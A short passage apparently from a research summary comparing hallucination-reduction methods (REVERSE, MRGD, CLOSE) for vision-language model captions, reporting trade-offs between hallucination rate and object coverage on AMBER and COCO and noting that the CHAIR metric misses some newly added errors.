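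On AMBER, REVERSE's strict setting halved the hallucination rate but also reduced coverage, the share of annotated objects that captions mention, from 51.0% to 26.9%. MRGD can reduce hallucinations without this loss. When Mañas and colleagues had it give equal weight to avoiding hallucinations and mentioning more objects, the hallucination rate on AMBER fell by 42% and coverage rose from 49.3% to 60.8%. MRGD needs more computation, however, because the model has to write 30 versions of every sentence.

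Captions can also lose objects without getting much shorter. At the 35% setting on COCO, *CLOSE* removed 15% of the labelled objects from Qwen3-VL-8B's captions but shortened them by only 3%, because the model added other text. In one LLaVA-1.5-7B caption, the method removed a hallucinated handbag, but the caption grew from 95 to 101 words. The new text described bottles scattered around a table, though the photograph showed only one bottle. CHAIR doesn't count the extra bottles as an error.
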